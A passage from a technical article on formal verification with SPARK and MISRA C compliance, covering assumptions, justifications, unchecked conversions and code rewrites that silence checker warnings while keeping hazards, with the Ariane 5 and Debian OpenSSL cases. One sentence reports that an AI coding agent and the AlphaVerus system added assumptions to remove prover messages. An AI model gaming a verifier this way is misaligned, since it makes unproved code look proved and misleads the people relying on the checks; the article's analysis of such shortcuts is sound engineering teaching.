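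A team can use the separate setting to keep run-time tests for assumptions and drop them for assertions that GNATprove has proved. This seems a sensible default for delivered software, because the remaining tests cover the conditions that nobody has proved. If the sensor sends 200, the failed test raises an exception before `Select_Gain` reaches the table. Someone still has to decide what the controller does after the exception.

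`Disable` has the opposite effect on conditions that GNATprove is supposed to prove. In an example from AdaCore, GNATprove reports that a postcondition might fail. When the policy for postconditions changes to `Disable`, GNATprove skips the postcondition and the message disappears. AdaCore therefore reserves this policy for assertions that will not compile, typically because a build lacks something they refer to. This escape hatch is easy to miss because the line that sets the policy may be far from the contract it affects.

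### Facts that the program text cannot establish

GCC's *Pragma Assume*, from the GNAT reference manual, describes the pragma as intended for stating assumptions about the external environment, which an engineer has to establish by examining things outside the program. GCC's example is code that works only if the type `Long_Long_Integer` has at least 64 bits. The pragma documents this requirement and can test it at run time. The number of data lines on a sensor is the same kind of fact, because an engineer can check it on a circuit diagram but not in the source code.

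The SPARK reference manual gives the example of a timer that counts the seconds since the system started, up to a maximum of 2⁶³ − 1. GNATprove cannot rule out an overflow when the program adds 1, because it has no information about how long the system will run. Operating procedures require a restart at least every three years, and the timer would need about 292 billion years to overflow, so the engineers assume that the timer is below its maximum. As a precaution, they make this assumption only if the maximum is 2⁶³ − 1. If someone later chooses a smaller type for the timer, the assumption no longer has any effect, and the overflow message returns.

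AdaCore also advises engineers to assume only what the code needs. In another of its examples, engineers expect that a device will never run long enough to reach 1,000 clock ticks. They give this as their reason, but they assume only that the count is below the largest integer, usually about 2.1 billion. If a device runs longer than expected and reaches 5,000 ticks, the assumption still holds even though their reason was wrong.

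AdaCore's user guide recommends `pragma Assume` for more than the purpose that GCC describes. When no prover can prove a correct check, AdaCore says the user can usually add the missing information with this pragma. This can happen with square roots and trigonometric functions, which GNATprove does not model well. A fact about a square root does not depend on the environment, so a mathematician could verify it, but GNATprove requires no more evidence for it than for a fact about a sensor.

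GNATprove also cannot distinguish either use from an assumption added only to remove a message. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports that an AI coding agent used the pragma this way, and that AlphaVerus, a system that generates verified Rust code, had the same problem.

### Justifying a single message

An engineer who is convinced that the index check cannot fail can leave the proof obligation unproved and justify the message:

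```ada
Gain := Gains (Raw);
pragma Annotate (GNATprove, False_Positive,
                 "array index check might fail",
                 "the sensor has four data lines");
```

The category `False_Positive` means that the check cannot fail even though GNATprove could not prove it, while `Intentional` means that the check can fail but the engineer does not consider this a bug. The choice serves only as documentation and does not affect the analysis. The third argument is a pattern that GNATprove compares with the text of its messages, and the last is the reason. AdaCore requires a reason here, but it is optional in `pragma Assume`.

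A justified check also remains visible in GNATprove's summary table. According to AdaCore, the column for justified checks counts only those with a `pragma Annotate`. If an engineer uses an assumption instead, GNATprove counts the check as proved. With assumptions, GNATprove would have counted the 16 justified run-time checks in AdaCore's sample project as proved.

AdaCore generally recommends `pragma Annotate` for simple run-time checks, because an assumption is more powerful and can help to prove more than one check. A justification silences a message and gives GNATprove no new fact. But later proofs can still depend on the justified check. Suppose the procedure goes on to read a second table with the same range:

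```ada
Gain := Gains (Raw);   --  index check justified
Trim := Trims (Raw);   --  index check proved
```

GNATprove proves the second index check because it analyzes only executions in which all earlier checks succeeded. It would prove the second check even if nobody had justified the first message, but the engineer would then still see a message about the condition the second proof depends on. AdaCore warns that an incorrect justification can hide other failures later in the same execution. If the sensor sends 200 and the program runs without run-time checks, the program reads outside both tables.

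An assumption can do more than a justified message because an engineer can place it anywhere and give it any condition, whether or not Ada has a check there. In the version with the fault branch, the assumption came before the division. If the engineer had justified the index message instead, GNATprove would still have reported the possible division by zero, because the division comes before the table access.

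Sometimes, though, the assumption is safer. Suppose again that the table shrinks from 16 gains to 8. With the assumption, GNATprove has to prove that a byte of at most 15 is also at most 7, which is false, so it reports the index. With the justification, GNATprove cannot prove the index check either, but its message has the same text as before, so the old justification still matches it. A reading of 12 now falls outside the table, and nobody sees a message. For a similar reason, AdaCore sometimes prefers an assumption at a call whose precondition may change. The engineer assumes the condition she has reason to believe, and if the precondition later becomes stronger than that, the proof fails.

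A justification can cover many messages. Placed after a single statement, it applies to that statement, but after a loop or an if statement it applies to the whole block. Directly after a subprogram body, it applies to the entire body and to the declaration with its contract. Its pattern needs to match only part of a message, so a justification at the end of a long procedure with the pattern "might fail" would silence most of the procedure's check messages, including any that later edits introduce. AdaCore lists warnings for a justification that matches no message and for one that matches only proved checks, but neither covers a justification that is too broad. NVIDIA requires peer review of both justifications and assumptions.

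### Suppressed warnings

GNATprove issues check messages and, separately, warnings about suspicious code, such as an assignment whose value the program never uses. Engineers can switch these warnings off with `pragma Warnings`, often for good reasons. For instance, a coding standard may require every variable to have an initial value, even if the program overwrites it immediately.

`pragma Warnings` has no effect on check messages, so an engineer cannot use it to suppress the message about the index. But some warnings concern escape hatches, reporting justifications that match nothing, assumptions that are always false, and imported functions with no list of global variables. A team that switches off all warnings to get cleaner output also loses these warnings.

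Suppression can also cover more than the engineer intended. `pragma Warnings` works on the text of the file, so it continues past the end of the subprogram until a matching pragma switches the warning back on or the file ends. `--warnings=off` suppresses all warnings, even explicitly enabled ones. To protect an important warning, a team can use `-D` to turn it into an error, which neither method can suppress.

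### The loss of Ariane 5 in June 1996

The first Ariane 5 rocket exploded because of an unprotected numeric conversion. The engineers had left it unprotected because they wrongly assumed that a value would always stay within a certain range. They made this assumption without using `pragma Assume`, and the conversion was not an Ada `Unchecked_Conversion`.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's Ada software converted the horizontal bias, a 64-bit floating-point number that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, to a 16-bit signed integer, whose maximum value is 32,767. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the horizontal bias became too large and the conversion raised an exception.

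The engineers had analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four of them, to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. They reasoned that the other three, including the horizontal bias, were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Several project partners agreed to this decision.

The system came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where the reasoning about the horizontal bias held. During the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight, the value could not reach the limit. On Ariane 5, however, horizontal velocity built up five times faster. What the engineers relied on had this form:

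the rocket flies like Ariane 4 ⇒ horizontal bias ≤ 32,767

The implication was true, but its premise was false for Ariane 5. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. The partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the system's requirements, so nobody tested the system against it.

The calculation was unnecessary. It belonged to a function that aligns the system before lift-off. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the project kept the function so that both rockets could use the same software.

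The rocket's two reference units ran identical software. The backup failed first, and the active unit failed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any exception, on the assumption that exceptions come from random hardware faults. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up.

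A run-time test of an assumption would have had the same weakness. The software detected the oversized value, but the response to the exception destroyed the rocket. The board suggested that the units could have continued to send their best estimates instead.

If the engineers had stated the limit in a `pragma Assume`, a prover would have accepted the conversion for both rockets, because the source code was the same. But the pragma would have recorded the assumption next to the conversion. The board found no reference to a justification in the source code, and concluded that the volume of documentation had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers, though not deliberately. It recommended that teams include trajectory data in specifications, give justification documents the same attention as code, and keep the documents consistent with the code. It also recommended that reviewers examine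 the substance of arguments, not just whether checks were done.

After the accident, simulations with the actual trajectory reproduced the failure. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced that the programme would switch off the alignment function after lift-off, keep the processor running when it detected a fault, and test the system's electronics with real trajectories.

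## Unchecked conversions between types

An engineer can also remove the index message by changing the value's type. GNATprove takes a variable's range from its type, so it can easily prove the index check if the sensor byte is stored in a variable that allows only 0 to 15. Ada's `Unchecked_Conversion` can put any byte in that variable without testing it. Pointer casts, unions and the library function `memcpy` are similar tools in C.

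### The same bits under another type

An ordinary Ada conversion converts the value, so the floating-point number 1.0 becomes the integer 1. It raises an exception if the value does not fit in the new type, as happened on Ariane 5. An unchecked conversion keeps the bits and changes only the type the program reads them as. The usual 32-bit pattern for 1.0 is hexadecimal 3F800000, which is 1,065,353,216 when read as an integer.

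According to the Ada Rapporteur Group's *Unchecked Type Conversions*, the Ada 2022 standard defines the result of an unchecked conversion only if the two types have the same size and compatible alignment, and the bits represent a value of the target type. The standard advises compilers not to add unnecessary run-time checks of this last condition. GCC's *Unchecked Conversion* states that the GNAT compiler follows this advice, places no restrictions on unchecked conversion, and warns only if the sizes differ.

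If the bits do not represent any value of the target type, the result is an invalid value. The table of gains shows how this happens. The example so far stored the byte as an Integer, which usually takes 32 bits, so the conversion needs two new types that each take 8:

```ada
type Raw_Byte    is mod 2 ** 8;                                 --  256 values
type Small_Index is new Raw_Byte range 0 .. 15 with Size => 8;  --  16 values

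function As_Index is new Ada.Unchecked_Conversion (Raw_Byte, Small_Index);
```

Eight bits have 256 patterns, of which only 16 are valid values of `Small_Index`. A reading of 200 has the pattern 1100 1000, and `As_Index` returns this pattern unchanged as a `Small_Index`.

### Why an invalid value undermines a proof

If the engineer writes `Gains (Integer (As_Index (Raw)))`, GNATprove has to prove the same trivial formula as for the excluded function `To_Index`. This time the premise that the result is between 0 and 15 comes from the type, so nobody had to write a postcondition or an assumption. If the sensor sends 200, the premise is false and the proof does not apply.

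The Ada Resource Association's *Data Validity*, from the Ada 2012 reference manual, says that Ada's other rules also assume that all objects have valid representations. A program may store the invalid result of a conversion in a variable and test its validity. If the program uses the result for anything else, execution is "erroneous", meaning the language no longer limits what can happen.

This can also make run-time checks less reliable. Since `Small_Index` and the table have the same range, a compiler may leave out the index check as redundant, so the program could read outside the table even in a build with run-time checks. According to GCC's *Validity Checking*, GNAT still checks by default the index in assignments to array components and in some other uses, and the selector of a case statement without a default branch. The switch `-gnatVD` turns these checks off, and an older edition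 of the same page warns that invalid values may then cause wild jumps or overwrite memory.

### What GNATprove checks

GNATprove would not accept `As_Index` in silence. It proves the index check but reports a new failed check at the declaration of the conversion, because the type is "unsuitable as a target for unchecked conversion". AdaCore's *Representation Issues*, a chapter of the SPARK reference manual, sets three main conditions:

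- The source and target have the same size.
- The source has no unused bits. GNATprove treats the conversion as a function, and two equal inputs could otherwise give different results because of bits that carry no meaning.
- Every bit pattern of the target is a distinct valid value. A target of N bits must have exactly 2ᴺ valid values.

`Small_Index` fails the third condition because it has 16 values rather than 2⁸ (256). Floating-point types also fail it, because some of their bit patterns represent "not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0, which SPARK does not count as a valid value.

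The same conditions apply to an overlay, where the programmer places one variable at the address of another so that both names refer to the same bits. A constant overlay works like a conversion in one direction. If the program can write to both variables, the overlay works like a conversion in both directions, so both types must be suitable targets. GNATprove also checks that the alignments are compatible.

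It performs these checks only if the address clause names another variable directly, in the form `with Address => Y'Address`, and that variable is part of a statically known object. For other addresses it relies on assumptions.

### The 'Valid attribute in old and new editions

Ada has a test for invalid values. If X is a number or another scalar, `X'Valid` is true only if its bits represent a value of its subtype. The Ada Rapporteur Group's *The Valid Attribute* recommends it for data from unchecked conversions, input and other languages, and evaluating it is safe even if X is invalid. A careful engineer might therefore store the result of `As_Index` in a variable `Index` and test it:

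```ada
if Index'Valid then
   Gain := Gains (Integer (Index));
else
   Retry_Delay := 1_000 / (200 - Integer (Raw));   --  division check proved
end if;
```

She might also justify the message about the conversion on the grounds that the program tests the result on the next line. GNATprove would then show no unproved checks. It assumes that `Index'Valid` is true, so it treats the second branch as unreachable and proves everything in it. But the running program does test the bits, so if the sensor sends 200, the program takes the second branch and divides by zero.

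SPARK's treatment of invalid values has changed over time:

| Edition | A conversion that can produce an invalid value | `'Valid` |
|---|---|---|
| Original SPARK 2014 manual | No check | Recommended to users as a test |
| 25.1 | GNATprove reports it | Assumed true |
| 2026 | GNATprove reports it, unless the engineer marks the conversion | Assumed true, except for marked objects |

The original edition of AdaCore's *Representation Issues* made users entirely responsible for validity. By edition 25.1, GNATprove checked conversions, but AdaCore noted that SPARK had no way to specify that input might be invalid. ISO/IEC's draft *Avoiding vulnerabilities in programming languages* (2022) states that a legal conversion in SPARK cannot produce an invalid value, but also advises programmers to apply `'Valid` to the result and handle both outcomes. A prover that assumes the result is always valid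 cannot check the code that handles an invalid one.

The 2026 edition of AdaCore's *SPARK User's Guide* has a section on a new annotation, `Potentially_Invalid`. AdaCore's *Specification Features* explains that it makes GNATprove allow for invalid values in the objects an engineer marks. If she marks a conversion, the message about an unsuitable target disappears. In exchange, GNATprove requires a proof that the value is valid wherever the program reads it:

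```ada
function As_Index is new Ada.Unchecked_Conversion (Raw_Byte, Small_Index)
  with Potentially_Invalid;

procedure Select_Gain
  (Raw : in Raw_Byte; Gain : out Positive; Fault : out Boolean)
is
   Index : constant Small_Index := As_Index (Raw) with Potentially_Invalid;
begin
   if Index'Valid then
      Gain  := Gains (Integer (Index));   --  validity and index checks proved
      Fault := False;
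   else
      Gain  := Safe_Gain;
      Fault := True;
   end if;
end Select_Gain;
```

GNATprove now models the test as it behaves at run time. If the engineer deletes the test, GNATprove reports that a validity check might fail. It also reports the faulty division if she puts it back into the second branch.

The older statement that `'Valid` always returns True is now correct only for unmarked objects. For these, GNATprove warns by default that it assumes the result. A team that relies on defensive tests should probably turn this warning into an error, because it identifies tests whose failure branch is proved only vacuously.

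Engineers cannot apply the `Potentially_Invalid` annotation to scalar parameters, or to scalar function results unless the function is imported, so they generally have to test a scalar for validity in the subprogram that converts it. The reference manual also seems to contradict itself about overlays, because one rule provides for overlaid objects with this annotation and another forbids them. Engineers can avoid this conflict by using an unchecked conversion instead of an overlay.

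Marking an object can also go wrong at the boundary between SPARK and unanalysed code. AdaCore gives the example of an imported function whose result type allows 1 to 127 and whose postcondition states that the result is invalid and equals −1. No number from 1 to 127 equals −1, so proofs that use this postcondition may be vacuous. GNATprove warns about this postcondition but accepts one that first requires the result to be valid and then gives its value.

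### Byte 200 as two four-bit fields

There is another way to satisfy the condition on the target type. The engineer can choose a type in which every pattern has a meaning:

```ada
type Nibble is mod 2 ** 4;   --  0 to 15, in 4 bits

type Two_Nibbles is record
   Low  : Nibble;
   High : Nibble;
end record with Size => 8, Object_Size => 8;

for Two_Nibbles use record
   Low  at 0 range 0 .. 3;
   High at 0 range 4 .. 7;
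end record;
```

Each field has 16 values, so the record has 16 × 16 = 256, exactly as many as there are patterns in 8 bits. Inside `Select_Gain`, the engineer copies the byte and lays the record over the copy:

```ada
   Copy  : aliased constant Raw_Byte := Raw;
   Parts : constant Two_Nibbles with Import, Address => Copy'Address;
begin
   Gain := Gains (Integer (Parts.Low));   --  index check proved
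```

The overlay meets the conditions because the sizes match, there are no unused bits, and every bit pattern is valid. `Parts.Low` cannot exceed 15, whatever the sensor sends, and GNATprove proves the index check without an assumption or a justification.

The number 200 is 12 × 16 + 8. On a processor that numbers bits from the low end, `Low` is 8 and `High` is 12, so the program selects entry 8 of the table and ignores `High`. Like `Raw mod 16`, this rewrite satisfies the rules and removes the memory error, but the controller applies a meaningless gain. The checker produced a message for `As_Index`. It produces none here, and its results are correct for every property it checks.

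A stronger contract would expose the change. If the postcondition required the gain for the actual reading when the reading is at most 15, and `Safe_Gain` otherwise, GNATprove could not prove it for this body. But the message would be hard to interpret, because GNATprove handles overlays imprecisely and has no information about the value of `Parts.Low` beyond its type. It would probably also fail to prove a correct body that used the same overlay. The warning that explains this limitation is off by default.

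The overlay can be used correctly. The previous section described a sensor that sets its top bit in every valid byte and sends 133 for a measurement of 5. Since 133 is 85 in hexadecimal, `High` is 8 and `Low` is 5, and the record decodes the byte correctly. A program can detect many faults in that sensor by testing that `High` is 8. For the sensor that should send only 0 to 15, it can test that `High` is 0. Either test rejects the byte 200. The rewrite is dangerous because the program discards `High`, the four bits that would have revealed the fault.

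### Values that GNATprove assumes to be valid

Some values reach SPARK code without any conversion that GNATprove can check:

| Source of the value | What GNATprove assumes |
|---|---|
| Code outside SPARK | The value is valid for its declared type, unless marked otherwise |
| A variable at a fixed hardware address | Every value the program reads from it is valid |
| A pointer made from an integer or address | It points to a valid value of the right type, and no other name can change that value |

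The second row shows a very short way to avoid the index message. If an engineer declares the sensor's register as a `Small_Index` instead of a `Raw_Byte`, GNATprove considers only 16 readings instead of all 256 and proves the index check, even though the hardware can still send 200. AdaCore's remedy is the approach that worked for `Read_Sensor`, which is to use a type wide enough for every reading and then test the range.

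AdaCore's example for the third row turns the number 30 into a pointer to an integer. GNATprove accepts this with warnings, although address 30 is unlikely to hold anything the program should read. It rejects conversions from pointers to integers because SPARK does not model addresses.

GNATprove has four warnings that it is guaranteed to issue. Two concern missing contracts, and the other two cover these cases. One reports an address that GNATprove supports only imprecisely, and the other reports a conversion from an address to a pointer. In edition 25.1, AdaCore listed the pointer warning among the defaults but not among the guaranteed ones. NVIDIA requires a peer review whenever a developer suppresses the address warning.

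### Pointer casts, unions and memcpy in C

C has no integer type restricted to 0 to 15, so any byte from the sensor is a valid `uint8_t`, and the program can still detect a bad index. The closest match to `Small_Index` is `bool`, which usually occupies a byte but has only two values. A C program can copy the byte 200 into a `bool`, but reading it back is undefined behaviour on typical compilers. ISO/IEC note that SPARK rejects the equivalent conversion from an 8-bit number to Boolean.

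C programs more often reinterpret larger values. Suppose the sensor sends packets of five bytes, with the reading first and a 32-bit time stamp after it:

```c
uint8_t  packet[5];
uint32_t stamp = *(uint32_t *)&packet[1];
```

The cast makes the program read four bytes as one number. This can go wrong in three ways:

- Alignment: many processors expect a 32-bit number at an address divisible by four. Elsewhere, the read may be slow, return a wrong value or stop the program.
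- Aliasing: C compilers may assume that a `uint32_t` pointer does not refer to an array of bytes. An optimising compiler can therefore move the read ahead of the code that fills the packet. Tests of an unoptimised build may never show this.
- Representation: the sensor may send the highest byte first while the processor stores the lowest byte first, so the program gets a valid but wrong number.

In MISRA C:2012, Rule 11.3 forbids casts between pointers to different object types, with an exception for casts to character pointers, which programs need in order to examine single bytes. It is a required rule, but several rewrites avoid it:

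| Way to read the time stamp | MISRA C:2012 rule it breaks | Hazards left |
|---|---|---|
| Direct pointer cast | 11.3 (required) | Alignment, aliasing, representation |
| Cast through a `void` pointer | 11.5 (advisory) | Alignment, aliasing, representation |
| Cast through an integer | 11.4 (advisory) | Alignment, aliasing, representation |
| Copy the bytes into a union, read the number | 19.2 (advisory) | Representation |
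| `memcpy` from the packet to the number | 21.15 (required) | Representation |
| `memcpy` with the number's address cast to `uint8_t *` | None of these | Representation |

The two workarounds that use casts are the worst. Writing `uint32_t *p = (void *)&packet[1];` removes the message about Rule 11.3, but the program still reads the same four bytes in the same way. An analyser should report Rule 11.5 instead, but that rule is advisory, and MISRA lets a project disapply advisory guidelines. If a project has disapplied Rule 11.5, perhaps because its callback functions receive `void` pointers, the analyser may report nothing.

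A plain `memcpy` solves the alignment and aliasing problems but breaks Rule 21.15, a required rule under which both pointers must have compatible types. Mismatched types often mean that someone passed the wrong variable. Adding a cast to `uint8_t *` makes the types match, and an exception in Rule 11.3 permits the cast. The analyser then reports no violation of either rule, and the rewritten code is good here, apart from the byte order.

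To deal with the byte order as well, the programmer can build the number by arithmetic:

```c
uint32_t stamp = ((uint32_t)packet[1] << 24) | ((uint32_t)packet[2] << 16)
               | ((uint32_t)packet[3] << 8)  |  (uint32_t)packet[4];
```

This version reinterprets nothing, states which byte comes first, and gives the same result on every processor.

Programmers can also write the two four-bit fields in C, as a union of a byte and a structure with two bit-fields. C leaves the order of bit-fields to the compiler, so when the sensor sends 200, the first field might be 8 with one compiler and 12 with another. Both values are valid indexes into the table of gains.

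### Drivers and protocol parsing

Programs that communicate with hardware must reinterpret bits, because data arrives as bytes and the program needs numbers. A temperature sensor might send −10 as the 16-bit pattern FFF6. This pattern is 65,526 when read as an unsigned number, and an ordinary conversion to a signed 16-bit type would fail its range check. An unchecked conversion gives −10. Both types have 65,536 values, so SPARK accepts the conversion and no invalid value can result.

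Overlays can serve the opposite purpose. In *Overlay allowability*, a discussion among Ada programmers, Criley (2000) described laying an array of bytes over a number in high-performance code. He called the technique "somewhat iffy" but had used it, and it worked as long as size, alignment and layout were right. These are largely the properties GNATprove now checks for overlays it supports.

SPARK rejects a direct conversion of 32 bits from a packet to Float, even if the sender never transmits an invalid bit pattern. Before 2026, an engineer could justify SPARK's message or exclude the code from analysis. Using `Potentially_Invalid` with a `'Valid` test is better because it also handles invalid patterns from a faulty sender.

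In C, a driver often reaches a device register by casting a fixed number to a pointer, which breaks Rule 11.4. The violation is legitimate if the number matches the hardware manual, but no analyser can confirm that from the source code. Ada's `Unchecked_Union` lets a record match a C union so that C and Ada programs can share data. ISO/IEC advise programmers to use it only in units that interface directly with C.

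Under the style guidelines in *Erroneous execution and bounded errors*, Ada programmers should use unchecked conversion only with the utmost care and isolate it in package bodies. Isolation makes the conversions easier to find and review. In SPARK, it helps only if GNATprove analyzes the package body, because the tool does not check the types of a conversion inside an excluded body.

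## Wrapper functions and rewrites that remove the warning and keep the hazard

The overlay of two four-bit fields removed the index message without any exemption, and ordinary arithmetic can do the same. GNATprove proves the index check in both of these lines:

```ada
Gain := Gains (Raw mod 16);             --  byte 200 selects entry 8
Gain := Gains (Integer'Min (Raw, 15));  --  byte 200 selects entry 15
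```

The second line clamps the byte, replacing any value above 15 with 15. Like the remainder, clamping removes the memory error, but the controller still acts on a broken sensor's output.

Taking the remainder maps 16 bytes to each table entry, and only one of them is a valid reading. If the reading drifts from 15 to 16, the controller jumps from the last gain to the first. Clamping avoids the jump, but 241 of the 256 bytes select entry 15, so a broken sensor looks like a working one at the top of its range.

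Either line can also be correct, depending on what a byte above 15 means. If the byte counts sixteenths of a turn, 16 is the same direction as 0, and the remainder is the right calculation. If the data sheet defines any reading above 15 as full scale, clamping is right. For the sensor in the example, such a byte means a fault, and a test that sends 200 and checks that `Fault` is true would expose both edits. Clamping becomes safe if the procedure also sets `Fault := Raw > 15` and the caller acts on it.

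Programmers can satisfy many MISRA C rules in this way. The rule numbers below are from MISRA C:2012. Most carry over to MISRA C:2025, but Parasoft counts three renumbered rules, and LDRA's *MISRA C 2025 the whys and wherefores of what's new* lists one rule that became a directive and two guidelines that MISRA merged into others.

### Discarded error codes and empty default branches

Rule 17.7 requires a program to use the value that a function returns. An ignored value may be an error code, or the programmer may have misunderstood the function. The rule accepts a cast to `void` as a sign that the programmer discards the value on purpose:

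```c
(void)set_valve(INLET, CLOSED);   /* returns -1 if the valve is stuck */
```

If the valve is stuck, the program carries on as if the valve had closed. Directive 4.7 does cover this hazard by requiring programs to test any error information that a function returns. But an error code in C is usually a plain integer, so an analyser needs a list of the functions that return one. GCC lets programmers mark such functions with `warn_unused_result`, and it has traditionally warned about an ignored result even when the call is cast to `void`, while Clang accepts the cast.

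A programmer can also evade Directive 4.7 by writing `if (set_valve(INLET, CLOSED) != 0) { /* ignore */ }`, which tests the error code and does nothing about it. A test that simulates a stuck valve would catch both this code and a call whose result is cast to `void`. The cast is harmless for a function such as `memcpy`, which returns a pointer that the caller already has.

Rule 16.4 requires every `switch` statement to have a default branch, so that the program has a response to values that no case covers. The branch must contain a statement or a comment, and a comment is enough:

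```c
switch (mode) {
    case MODE_IDLE:   torque = 0;          break;
    case MODE_DRIVE:  torque = requested;  break;
    default:          /* cannot happen */  break;
}
```

Suppose `torque` is a global variable that the program updates every control cycle. If a fault elsewhere sets `mode` to 7, `torque` keeps its last value and the motor keeps turning.

The empty branch can also disable a more useful check. If `mode` has an enumerated type, GCC's `-Wswitch` option reports every named value that lacks a case, but only if the statement has no default branch. An engineer who later adds `MODE_BRAKE` will get no warning. The stricter option `-Wswitch-enum` reports the missing case even when there is a default branch.

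A default branch that sets `torque` to zero and records a fault removes the hazard. An empty default branch is fine when the program should do nothing, as in a menu that ignores unknown keys.

### Dummy initial values

The quickest way to comply with Rule 9.1, the rule against reading unset local variables, is to give the variable a value where the program declares it:

```c
uint16_t pressure = 0u;   /* added to silence the analyser */

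if (sensor_ready()) {
    pressure = read_pressure();
}
if (pressure < PRESSURE_LIMIT) {
    open_inlet();
}
```

If `pressure` is not initialised to zero, an analyser reports that it may have no value when the sensor is not ready. Nobody has decided what the program should do without a reading. Initialising `pressure` to zero makes the code comply, but the program then treats a missing reading as an empty tank and opens the inlet.

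Other tools can no longer detect the error either. Valgrind, which monitors a program's memory while it runs, can report the use of uninitialised data, but `pressure` now always holds a defined value. To find the error, someone has to think of running a test in which the sensor is not ready.

The zero is still better than leftover memory, because the program behaves the same way each time and an attacker cannot choose the value. Sometimes it is a complete fix. In the engine example from Bagnara and colleagues, the function already tests whether the pointer is null before using it, so a null initial value is safe. In another of their examples, an operating system function fills an array with a device's address and copies the whole array to a user's program. If the address is shorter than the array, the remaining bytes leak system memory. Filling the array with zeros first stops the leak.

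In both of these examples, the code that receives the zero treats it as "nothing here", but in the tank example, zero is a possible reading. An initial value outside the sensor's range would work there, provided the program tests for it before opening the inlet.

### Home-made allocators and explicit stacks

Rule 21.3 forbids `malloc`, `free` and the related library functions. Programs that use them can run out of memory, lose track of blocks, use a block after releasing it, or break up the free memory into pieces too small to use. A programmer can avoid the forbidden names by writing a replacement:

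```c
static uint8_t pool[4096];
static size_t  used = 0u;

void *pool_get(size_t n)
{
    void *p = &pool[used];
    used += n;
    return p;
}
```

This is worse than `malloc`, which returns a null pointer when it has no memory left. `pool_get` never reports failure, so after 4,096 bytes it returns addresses beyond the array. It also does not align blocks, so after a request for three bytes, the next block may start at an address where the processor cannot read a 32-bit number.

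Directive 4.12 forbids dynamic memory allocation in any form, so the pool still breaks MISRA C. But an analyser can find a call to `malloc` by name, whereas it would have to infer from the code that `pool_get` is an allocator. Leak detectors have the same difficulty, and Valgrind can track a home-made pool only if the programmer adds annotations.

A pool can be a real fix if the engineers prove a bound on how many blocks are in use at once. Suppose a program has eight tasks that exchange messages of at most 64 bytes, and no task ever holds more than four messages. A pool of 32 blocks of 64 bytes can then never run out, because 8 × 4 = 32. All blocks have the same size, so the free memory cannot break up into pieces too small to use, and finding a free block can take a short, fixed time. The remaining hazard is that a task can use a block after giving it back, which the engineers can prevent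 by allocating every block at start-up and never releasing any.

A bound also decides whether a replacement for recursion, which Rule 17.2 forbids, is safe. To visit every node of a tree without recursion, a programmer can keep the waiting nodes in an array:

```c
const node *stack[64];
size_t top = 1u;

stack[0] = root;
while (top > 0u) {
    const node *n;
    top--;
    n = stack[top];
    visit(n);
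    if (n->left  != NULL) { stack[top] = n->left;   top++; }
    if (n->right != NULL) { stack[top] = n->right;  top++; }
}
```

No function calls itself, so the code complies with Rule 17.2. At each level the loop removes one node and adds up to two, so the number of waiting nodes can grow by one per level. A tree with 65 levels can make the program write past the end of the array. The recursive version would probably have handled a tree of that depth. On hardware that guards the end of the call stack, a stack overflow stops the program, while a write past the end of this array silently changes other data.

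Rule 18.1 forbids pointer arithmetic that leaves an array, and it also applies to array indexes. The rule is undecidable, so an analyser may report only a possible violation, or nothing. The sound version compares `top` with 64 before each addition and reports when the tree is too deep. Alternatively, the engineers can limit the tree's depth where the program builds it. The recursive version would then be safe too, and the team could keep it under a deviation.

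Replacing recursion with an array has an advantage in SPARK. GNATprove's Silver level does not cover running out of memory, so a proved recursive procedure can still overflow the stack. With an array, GNATprove has to prove that every index is in range, and it reports the missing bound.

### A forbidden call in a library

A programmer can also move the dangerous code, unchanged, to a place the analyser does not read. Rule 21.7 forbids `atoi`, which converts text to an integer. If the number is too large for an `int`, the behaviour is undefined. If the text contains no number, `atoi` returns 0, which the caller cannot distinguish from a real zero.

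```c
/* text.c, in a library outside the analysis */
int text_to_int(const char *s) { return atoi(s); }

/* control.c, inside the analysis */
target = text_to_int(message);
```

The analyser finds a call to an unknown function with an acceptable name. MISRA has separate requirements for code adopted from elsewhere, but they help only if the project declares the library as adopted code. Even without the source, a list of the symbols in the library's object files would show that the library uses `atoi`.

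The wrapper could also remove the hazard. Suppose `text_to_int` first checks that the text consists of one to four digits, and otherwise reports an error. The largest possible number is 9,999, which fits even in a 16-bit `int`. The library would still violate Rule 21.7, but the call would be safe. Engineers often put a risky function behind a single checked wrapper for this reason. They should then include the file in the analysis and record a deviation for that one call.

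### Debian's OpenSSL package, 2006 to 2008

One of the best-known cases of a harmful edit made to quiet a checker happened in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, and affected OpenSSL, an encryption library that many programs use. The case involved neither MISRA C nor SPARK. OpenSSL generates secret keys from random numbers, which it computes from unpredictable data collected in an "entropy pool".

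Valgrind reported that OpenSSL used uninitialised memory. Edge (2008), in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects*, shows the two places in the source file that produced the warnings:

```c
/* line 247, in the function behind RAND_add */
MD_Update(&m,buf,j);

/* line 467, in the function behind RAND_bytes */
#ifndef PURIFY
MD_Update(&m,buf,j); /* purify complains */
#endif
```

`MD_Update` mixes the contents of a buffer into the pool. The two calls look the same but have different purposes. The one in `RAND_bytes`, which gives a program random bytes, mixes in the old contents of the program's buffer before filling it. Those contents are often uninitialised and add little or nothing, so OpenSSL's developers had already provided a way to switch this call off for Purify, a tool similar to Valgrind. The call in `RAND_add` mixes in all the proper random data, including the data from the operating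 system.

Cox (2008), in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, explains why Valgrind also flagged line 247. Some callers read random data into a buffer and passed the whole buffer to `RAND_add`, even if the data filled only part of it. OpenSSL's developers did this deliberately, reasoning that leftover memory might add some unpredictability and could do no harm.

On 1 May 2006, the package's Debian maintainer asked on OpenSSL's mailing list about removing both lines. He quoted them without naming the functions that contained them, and wrote that he had "no idea what effect this really has" on the random number generator. Someone who appeared to be an OpenSSL developer replied that he was in favour of removing them if it helped with debugging. A second person agreed, but believed that only one line was at issue because the other was already disabled. A reader of Cox's article pointed out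 that the first reply could have referred to a temporary change for debugging, and Cox conceded that this was possible.

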